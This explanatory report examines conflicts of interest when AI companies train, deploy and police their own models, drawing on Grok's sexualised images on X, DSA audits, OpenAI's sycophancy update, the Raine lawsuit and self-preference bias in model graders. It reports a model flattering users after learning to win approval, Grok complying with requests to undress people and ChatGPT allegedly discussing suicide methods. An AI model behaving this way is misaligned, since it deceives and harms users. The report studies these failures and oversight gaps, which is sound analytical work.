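# Conflicts of interest when one company trains AI models and also polices them

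## Four roles in one company and the conflict between them

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models usually also judge whether those models are safe. The same company tests a model before release, decides whether the results are good enough, releases it to the public, writes the rules on what it may produce, and stores the records that would show whether the rules work. Drug makers, banks and newspapers have faced similar problems, and their industries and governments have tried many ways of dividing the jobs or having outsiders check them. Outside checks on AI companies are new, and the companies being checked have a large say in how they are run.

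A developer trains a model, and a deployer offers it to users and earns from its use. A moderator sets and enforces the rules on what the model or its users may produce and share. A data holder controls the training data, usage logs and test results anyone would need to check a claim about the model.

Four large companies combine all of these roles, each in its own way:

- SpaceX, the rocket company, bought the developer of the chatbot Grok in February 2026 and with it the social network X, whose rules it now sets and which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a "distribution and data engine" for its AI.
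- Meta moderates Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, offers its assistant inside all four, as it explained in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), and trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's use of its AI features, according to Meta's account of its training data.
- Google trains the Gemini models, offers them in its own products, and owns YouTube, where it polices AI-made video and holds the videos and viewing records.
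- OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, learns from users' conversations unless they opt out (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*), and enforces its own rules and hears the appeals itself (OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*).

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they are trusted to make a judgment and have a stake in its outcome, whether or not the stake sways them. The standard analysis comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) separates the primary interest, which is the purpose of the professional's work (such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of a study), from secondary interests such as money, promotion and recognition. Most secondary interests are legitimate. A conflict exists when people have good reason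 to believe that the circumstances create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one.

By this definition, a conflict of interest is a risk, identified from experience with similar cases. Saying that a doctor has a conflict doesn't accuse the doctor of anything, so a doctor who protests that money would never influence a prescription has missed the point. Asking to be judged by results doesn't help either, because many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

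The concept of a conflict of interest needs some adjustment to fit a company. Unlike a doctor, who has a professional duty to the patient, a company owes its shareholders a return, so its interest in sales is not in itself a conflict. The conflict begins when the company asks others to rely on a safety claim, which is a statement that a system, safeguard or decision meets a stated level of safety. The accuracy of the claim is then the primary interest, and revenue, the release date and the pride of the team that built the model are secondary interests.

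Thompson also says conflicts vary in severity. The risk of undue influence grows with the size of the gain, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the discretion of the person judging. The potential harm grows with the number of people at stake and shrinks when someone independent can review the decision. A developer that grades its own leading model has a severe conflict by nearly all of these measures, because the relationship is permanent, the sums are enormous, and few settled standards limit its discretion over what counts as a pass.

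Bias and deceit need separate treatment. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US framework for medicine that builds on Thompson's work, cites research suggesting that even small gifts can influence people's decisions without their noticing. In AI testing, someone who hopes for a clean result may, in good faith, read an ambiguous output as harmless or look for bugs in the test only after a bad score. Deceit requires knowledge, as when a company has evidence that a safeguard fails but tells the public that it works.

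An outsider who rereads the company's records can correct for much of the bias. Deceit is harder to correct for, because the records may be false or incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

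### What each pair of roles rewards

Strict moderation can hurt the business of a deployer that also moderates. Refusing a request makes the product worse for somebody, banning an account loses a customer, and human reviewers cost money. In a filing quoted by Social Media Today, SpaceX said it planned to raise X's revenue partly "by increasing engagement across our users". A moderator who takes down popular but harmful posts works against that plan. Leniency can also lose money, because advertisers may leave a platform that embarrasses them. The company therefore has an incentive to choose whatever rules earn the most, which can be too loose on one subject and too strict on another.

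When the same company develops and deploys a model, its release schedule can influence its testing. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest": the company that must decide whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. A developer can also inflate a model's score by trying many variants and reporting the best, even if every measurement is honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives an example from performance testing that Singh and colleagues documented. Meta privately tried 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true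 level.

A company that both trains and moderates a model has a reason to blame the user. Any forbidden output could be classified as misuse by the user or as a defect in the model, and calling it a defect means admitting a fault in the company's own product. The company may also prefer to block one embarrassing output with a filter, because that is cheaper, even when the evidence supports retraining the model.

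The company's role as data holder affects all its other roles. Users trust the company to guard what they write, while its developers want to train on it. Fortune (2023) reported on a new X privacy policy that allowed this. Usage logs also contain evidence of harm. A deployer that counts how often its chatbot gave dangerous advice creates a record that plaintiffs could use in court, so it has an incentive not to count. A moderator can publish the number of posts it removed and withhold its estimate of the number it missed. These omissions require no false statements, but they leave outsiders without the evidence they would need to detect lenient moderation or a test that makes a model look better than it is.

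### How much a pass is worth

A lenient assessor makes a test less valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 of every 100 AI systems are safe, and two assessors each pass 95% of the safe ones. The independent assessor passes 20% of the unsafe systems, while the lenient assessor passes 80% of them.

| Out of 100 systems | Independent assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
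| Safe systems that pass | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All systems that pass | 80 | 92 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is safe | 76/80 = 95% | 76/92 ≈ 83% |

Before any test, an outsider should be 80% confident that a given system is safe. A pass from the independent assessor raises that to 95%. A pass from the lenient one raises it to only about 83%, so that test is barely worth running. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by the chance that a safe system passes, divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. The odds start at 4 to 1. A pass from the independent assessor multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and a pass from the lenient one multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.

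The same principle applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the strength of the evidence from a result depends on how sharply the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack works 90% of the time on both kinds, its failure gives the tester no evidence about which kind the model is.

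Kaur also shows how weak an honest test can be. Suppose an unsafe model produces a certain harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. The unsafe model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without producing the harm. That result would raise confidence that the model is acceptable from the same 80% to only about 84%. A company can therefore get the same effect as hiring a lenient assessor by choosing a small test for a rare harm.

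Outsiders rarely know how strict an assessor is. Suppose they think a company's in-house team is equally likely to be as strict as the independent assessor or as lax as the lenient one. They would then give an unsafe system a 50% chance of passing, and a pass would raise their confidence that the system is safe to about 88%. If they knew the team was strict, a pass would raise it to 95%. The conflict of interest alone therefore lowers outsiders' confidence, even when it hasn't affected the team's judgment. For much the same reason, Thompson makes public confidence one of the two purposes of conflict-of-interest rules, alongside sound judgment.

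### The case for checking in-house

Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, point out that conflict-of-interest rules can miss real conflicts or forbid arrangements that should not be a problem, typically because the rule-makers underestimate the harm a ban does. Forbidding developers to test and police their own models would do a good deal of harm.

The people who trained a model know what went into it, which failures turned up and where to look for more. Thompson gives a medical parallel. A scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent has an obvious stake in the trial, but may have to help design it if the results are to be scientifically valid. Some tests are also hard for outsiders to run. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. OpenAI explained in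 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major laboratories. It therefore ran them itself, asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and changed it in response.

Insiders also work faster than outside examiners and can fix what they find. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An in-house team can test each version as it appears. When moderators notice a new way around a safeguard, they can send the logs directly to the engineers who can retrain the model. An outside examiner might find the same flaw but would have to persuade someone else to fix it.

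Secrecy is also sometimes right. A precise account of how a model's protections against biological weapons fail would help people defeat them. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside auditing but accept that many details should stay confidential. Privacy can also make companies more candid. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports a warning from BSA, a software trade group, that companies forced to publish their self-assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly. BSA's members have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible.

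Concern for its reputation also gives a developer a selfish reason to test honestly. Its name is on the product, and it may suffer more from a scandal than any hired examiner would. SpaceX warned investors that harmful output from its AI could bring investigations, legal liability and damage to its brand. The argument works best for failures that are quick and visible, because customers cannot punish a harm they never hear of, and the company that holds the data has much influence over what they hear. Brundage and colleagues also observe that, without outside checks, a careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one at lower cost.

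These are strong reasons for insiders to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for anyone else to accept their results without checking. The need for secrecy, for instance, is a reason to show sensitive evidence to an examiner under a duty of confidence, as companies already do with financial auditors. NTIA concluded that self-assessment and independent evaluation are both important and that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough by itself. Independence is not enough by itself either. On the numbers above, an independent assessor with such poor access that it misses half of all unsafe systems would raise confidence only to 88%, the same level as the strict in-house team that outsiders did not know whether to trust.

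### Five questions for any arrangement

External verification means that an outside party checks a company's safety claim. Its value depends on who controls the details of the check, and five questions cover most of those details.

1. Who picks the examiner? A company with a free choice can pick the mildest candidate, and the candidates know this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
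2. Who pays? An examiner that lives on fees from the company under examination puts its next contract at risk with a harsh report, even if no single payment depends on the verdict. Bond issuers, for example, pay the agencies that rate their bonds.
3. Who holds the evidence? Access runs from the public product alone up to that of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who sees almost as much as an employee. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that teams which designed the tests, but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them, never achieved more than partial independence.
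4. Who controls publication? OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Even if a company uses such a power for nothing else, readers cannot tell a report that needed no changes from one that lost an awkward paragraph.
5. Who can act on a bad finding? Thompson requires reviewers to be effective as well as independent. If only the company can delay a release or withdraw a model, the examiner's worst finding is still just advice.

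## Grok and X under one owner

Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and in 2023 founded xAI to build the chatbot Grok. xAI bought X in March 2025, so it already owned the platform when regulators began asking about Grok's images in January 2026. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX has since signed a White House accord on outside audits.

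The same owner can handle a single photograph in all four roles. xAI trains Grok partly on X posts, and Grok has its own account on X. When a user tags that account under someone's picture and asks for a change, Grok posts the altered version as a public reply. X's moderators apply X's rules to decide whether the reply can stay up, and X keeps the records of who asked for it and how many people saw it.

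The developer also supplies the technology that ranks posts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that X released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. A model built on Grok's architecture now predicts which posts each user will want, and X has replaced complex rules about toxic posts with simpler signals based on users' reports. The company's AI can therefore both produce an image and influence how many people see it.

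### The images and the attempts to stop them

X made Grok free to all its users in December 2024, including image generation. In the summer of 2025, xAI added a generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Users documented prohibited images of minors on 25 December, according to PPC Land.

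Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites industry watchdogs as saying that, at a peak in early January, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in images without their consent. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a count by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, an average of more than 8,000 an hour.

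The CCDH also estimated that Grok had posted about 23,000 sexualised images of children over eleven days. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and scaled up the result. The estimate implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move the total by roughly a fifth in either direction. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the estimate as a minimum and treats all the images as child sexual abuse material, which is more than a sample of this kind can establish. These totals cover what Grok posted on X, and only the company could count the images people made privately.

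The company tightened its limits in stages. On 9 January, Grok began showing X users a message that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, while the standalone Grok app still let anyone make them for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts and added further restrictions in unspecified places where such content is illegal. The British broadcaster LBC pointed out that X did not say whether people could still make the images in the standalone app and share them on X. Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women to the app and asked it to show them in bikinis. The app made short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters had not requested.

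Reuters ran the most systematic check, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often stated that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade someone. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok made two more images of him.

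The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, after asking the company for comment, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Its compliance rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with samples this small the drop could easily be due to chance. Reuters found, however, that Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised images in such numbers. The new restrictions had therefore reduced what strangers could see on X much more than what a user could make in private. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test did not measure how Grok handled the most extreme requests.

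### Blaming the user

At the start of January, X's Safety account said that anyone who used or prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The company's position has some merit, because the user chooses the victim and writes the request. British law also puts responsibility on users. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

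Even if the user is guilty, however, the company may be too. When someone uploads an image made elsewhere, X hosts the image and can remove it and ban the person. When Grok makes the image, the company has also supplied the tool, carried out the request and published the result from its own account. James Broomhall, a lawyer at Grosvenor Law, told Reuters that xAI could face large fines in Britain if it had failed to police its tools, and perhaps criminal liability if someone proved that it had deliberately set up the chatbot to make such images. xAI replied to Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

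In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift, made with software that X did not own, spread across the network. X said it was removing the images and acting against the accounts that posted them, and it temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. When its own chatbot was the source of such images two years later, X's first restriction was to require a subscription. That looks like favouritism, but the comparison is rough because Swift is one of the most famous people in the world and X acted only after tens of millions of people had seen the images.

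### What common ownership explains

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Google and Meta own bigger platforms than X and combine the same four roles, so combining the roles cannot be enough by itself to produce a chatbot that undresses strangers in images. Their chatbots' refusals are also evidence against the idea that owning a large social network corrupts a developer's judgment. ChatGPT's refusal is consistent with that idea, because OpenAI has no social network on the scale of X.

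xAI's own choices explain more of what Grok was willing to do. The company had marketed a mode for sexual content, and Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She sets that against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. A separate owner for X would have changed neither fact. It would not have fixed the standalone app either, where X's moderators had no part in deciding what Grok made.

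Common ownership helps explain how the images reached so many people and why nobody outside the company could stop them quickly. An independent X could have suspended Grok's account, as it might with any outside supplier whose software was posting abusive pictures by the thousand. Instead, X's moderators would have had to shut off their own parent company's product. The subscription rule came fifteen days after users documented images of minors on 25 December, and the wider block came five days after that.

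A conflict of interest could explain the delay, but so could an understaffed team or a sincere preference for fewer restrictions. According to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, the problem was deliberate, and stricter internal rules would have done little to prevent it.

### The European rules already in force

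The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was meant to catch problems like this early. It places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X has reported over 94 million. Four of those duties bear on Grok:

- Under Article 34, a platform must assess the "systemic" risks of its service every year, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. It must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
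- Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.
- Under Article 37, it must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance.
- Under Article 40, it must give qualified researchers access to data, including data that is already public on the platform.

The platform writes its own risk assessment, so it makes the first decision about what to include. X had published three annual assessments by the end of 2025, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She examined how the two services fit together, legally and technically, and concluded that X was not entitled to leave Grok out as a separate product. In her view, each of the three versions of Grok was either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. The European Commission, which enforces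 these rules, has not yet decided the question.

The most recent of those assessments is hard to reconcile with what followed. X (2025) wrote in August that "all products go through safety checks" before deployment, and that it had a process for spotting features likely to have a critical impact. It also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. The assessment covered the year to June 2025, before spicy mode arrived, so X could not have been describing that feature. But by then its users had been making images with Grok for six months.

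X was also withholding data from the researchers best placed to check such ratings. On 5 December 2025, three weeks before the images of minors appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for a deceptive verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X had failed to give researchers effective access to public data, according to the European law journal eucrim. X responded two days later by closing the Commission's advertising account, accusing the Commission of exploiting a flaw in the ad system. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with the law.

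### What X's auditors had concluded

Under the DSA, a platform chooses and pays its own auditor. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), this independent firm must add recommendations wherever its opinion is not fully positive. It grades compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

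X first hired FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, whose August 2024 report was published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI found that X applied its rules inconsistently and appeared to treat verified accounts and those with large followings differently from ordinary ones. It could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. FTI stated that its fee did not depend on the outcome.

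*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared all 19 first-round audits and found that only X's, conducted by FTI, contained negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. FTI also objected that X treated limiting the reach of borderline posts, rather than removing them, purely as a safeguard, even though the posts it left up might do harm.

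X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. Its main reasons were that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired a different firm, BDO, for the following year.

BDO's audit, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), gave 51 requirements a positive grade, with or without comments, and gave no opinion on ten, including the central duties on risk assessment, risk reduction and researchers' access to public data. BDO explained that the Commission's proceedings suggested possible violations, but that it had not seen enough of the evidence or reasoning behind them to design proper tests. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. X also helped define the standard for its own audit,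 because it was responsible for interpreting the legal requirements and developing benchmarks for meeting them.

BDO gave a "negative" overall opinion only because of the ten gaps. It wrote that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". An outsider would have learned little from the label anyway, since the Dutch journal Compact (2026) counted 19 platforms with negative overall opinions in that round.

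Albert sees the change of auditor as an attempt to escape scrutiny, since BDO's silence on the disputed duties was predictable. The timing supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because the DSA allows platforms to switch auditors and other EU audit rules require them to do so from time to time, partly to protect independence. Whatever the motive, under the industry group's advice a Commission investigation into a duty can stop the outside audit of that duty, possibly for years, when there is most reason to have one.

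It is less clear that a better audit would have prevented the images. FTI criticized X's general methods for assessing risk, and the period it audited ended four months before Grok became free to all X users. By the end of 2025, X had been clearly warned that those methods were poor, its replacement auditor had not tested them, and X had stated that it checked products before launch. X also began resisting its auditor before xAI bought the network, so the merger cannot have caused that resistance.

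### Three regulators with different remits

In Britain, how the law treats an image depends on where Grok makes it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against search services, publishers of pornography, and services where users share material with each other, such as X. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot, it does not search the web, and it cannot generate pornography. When a chatbot is covered, the act applies to an image it makes without a web search only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images. It could examine only whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography.

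Ofcom's remit therefore covered an altered photograph that Grok posted on X, but not the same photograph made in the app, at least until somebody posted it. The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can cover some of this gap. On 3 February it began investigating whether X and xAI handled personal data lawfully while developing and deploying Grok, and whether they built safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

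The European Commission's case depends on the link between Grok and X. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 26 January that the Commission would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network, and whether X had sent it a special risk report before launching functions with a critical impact. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's Grok-based recommendation system. It had already asked X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic content that summer, so it knew of problems with Grok's public posts months before the sexualised images.

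| Regulator | What it is examining | Main limit | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content | Cannot investigate illegal images made in the standalone app | Open since 12 January; no provisional decision by its 14 October update |
| ICO | How X and xAI used personal data, and Grok's safeguards | Harm must involve personal data | Opened 3 February |
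| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | The duties fall on X, so Grok must count as part of X or a related system | Opened 26 January; undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom has tested X and Grok itself as well as using the company's records. Its researchers ran the tests in February and March from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts that had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It plans another update before the end of the year and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

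On hate and terrorist posts, by contrast, Ofcom relies largely on X's own figures. In May, X promised to review users' reports faster and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that X's first data showed it had met the targets, but that Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such content. Speed targets do not measure whether reviewers made the right decisions.

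The Commission's case could take much longer. On 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening proceedings against Meta, it announced preliminary findings that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Those findings rest on the same kinds of duty as the Grok case and could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In the same week, an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect, and Vergnolle asked whether a new law was the best answer when the Commission had not finished enforcing the old one.

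## ChatGPT and OpenAI's checks on its own product

In January 2026, ChatGPT refused the requests to undress people that Grok granted. But nine months earlier, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT because users liked it, even though some of its own testers had doubts. OpenAI later explained the decision publicly, in enough detail for outsiders to see how it had given measures of popularity more weight than the testers' judgment.

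### The flattery update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

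Part of the cause was a change in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

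OpenAI then checked the model in four ways:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm that a malicious user might cause.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.

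None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI discourages it in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A few testers felt uneasy about an update that had done well on OpenAI's formal measures, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. It did not say who made the decision.

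The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also get good ratings in the test.

A commercial motive could explain the decision, since a deployer needs its product to be popular and can easily overrule a tester's unease. But a reviewer with no stake in the product might have made the same choice when weighing favourable user data against a vague impression. An outside examiner who ran only OpenAI's tests would also have passed the model. Outsiders would have helped most if they had been free to add a test of their own.

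OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. X took fifteen days to impose its first restriction on Grok. The flattery was easy for OpenAI to spot and easy to reverse, and the company didn't need anyone else's permission to act.

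OpenAI also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. These changes left the decision to release a model with OpenAI. The company published no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the flattering model. They also cannot tell how many testers objected.

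### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI admitted in the same account that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In August 2025, the parents of one such user, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the flattery update, so the update cannot have influenced his conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI.

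The parents allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people who could have supported him and discussed methods of suicide with him. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they also allege that OpenAI's own systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to the parents' figures in Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Yet the last image Adam sent, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the parents' account in Courthouse News.

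The dispute centres on what happened after the flags. According to Fortune (2025), Adam's parents allege that the chatbot kept talking to him, and that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. If the numbers are right, OpenAI's software recognised the danger in many of the messages, but the company had not connected that software to an adequate response. The 0% score would be a plain technical error. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect the response, because interrupting conversations will annoy some users who were in no danger.

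There are also good reasons to be cautious about intervening. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, said AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognise distress and respond appropriately, and that having people monitor conversations would raise privacy concerns.

In October 2025 the parents alleged that, in the months before Adam's death, OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards against ChatGPT engaging in conversations about self-harm, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported for Time. This changed their accusation from "reckless indifference" to the more serious "intentional misconduct".

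OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Both sides' counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still say harmful things. No court had tested either account when OpenAI filed that reply. In the earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, the judge had let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

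### What a lawsuit can bring out

The public learned of these numbers because a family had their dead son's chat history and went to court. No auditor or regulator had published them. The 377 flags may not have come from OpenAI's own monitoring. They appeared in the original complaint, before a defendant has usually had to hand over its internal records. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so anyone who had Adam's messages could have scored them afterwards. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time. OpenAI's logs would show whether they did, which flags they raised and whether anyone saw them.

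A lawsuit also covers only one user, and it is brought because the outcome was terrible. To judge OpenAI's moderation as a whole, an outsider would need to know how many other users sent messages with similar scores, how many of them were in real danger, and what happened when ChatGPT responded differently. OpenAI holds that data. If the two sides settle, even the logs in Adam's case may never become public.

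The case strengthens the incentive not to measure harms, because nobody could accuse a company without a self-harm detector of ignoring 377 warnings. Protecting companies that measure such harms honestly, or requiring all companies to do so, would remove the advantage of not measuring them.

### Models that grade their own maker's models

Expert testers are slow and expensive, and developers now routinely use language models to grade other models' answers. A company that uses its own model as the grader may add a technical bias to its commercial one. Researchers call this bias self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own answers, or those of closely related models, more generously than they deserve.

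Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers against checklists of requirements. For computer code, the researchers ran 5,685 tests on answers to 177 problems to establish which requirements each answer met. Among the requirements that answers failed, they counted how often each judge wrongly marked one as met. They then divided the judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

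They also used HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published. It has no objectively correct verdicts, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of a panel of five models. Results for six of the twelve judges varied widely:

| Model acting as judge | Accuracy on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 91% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
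| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 95% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 79% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 65% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

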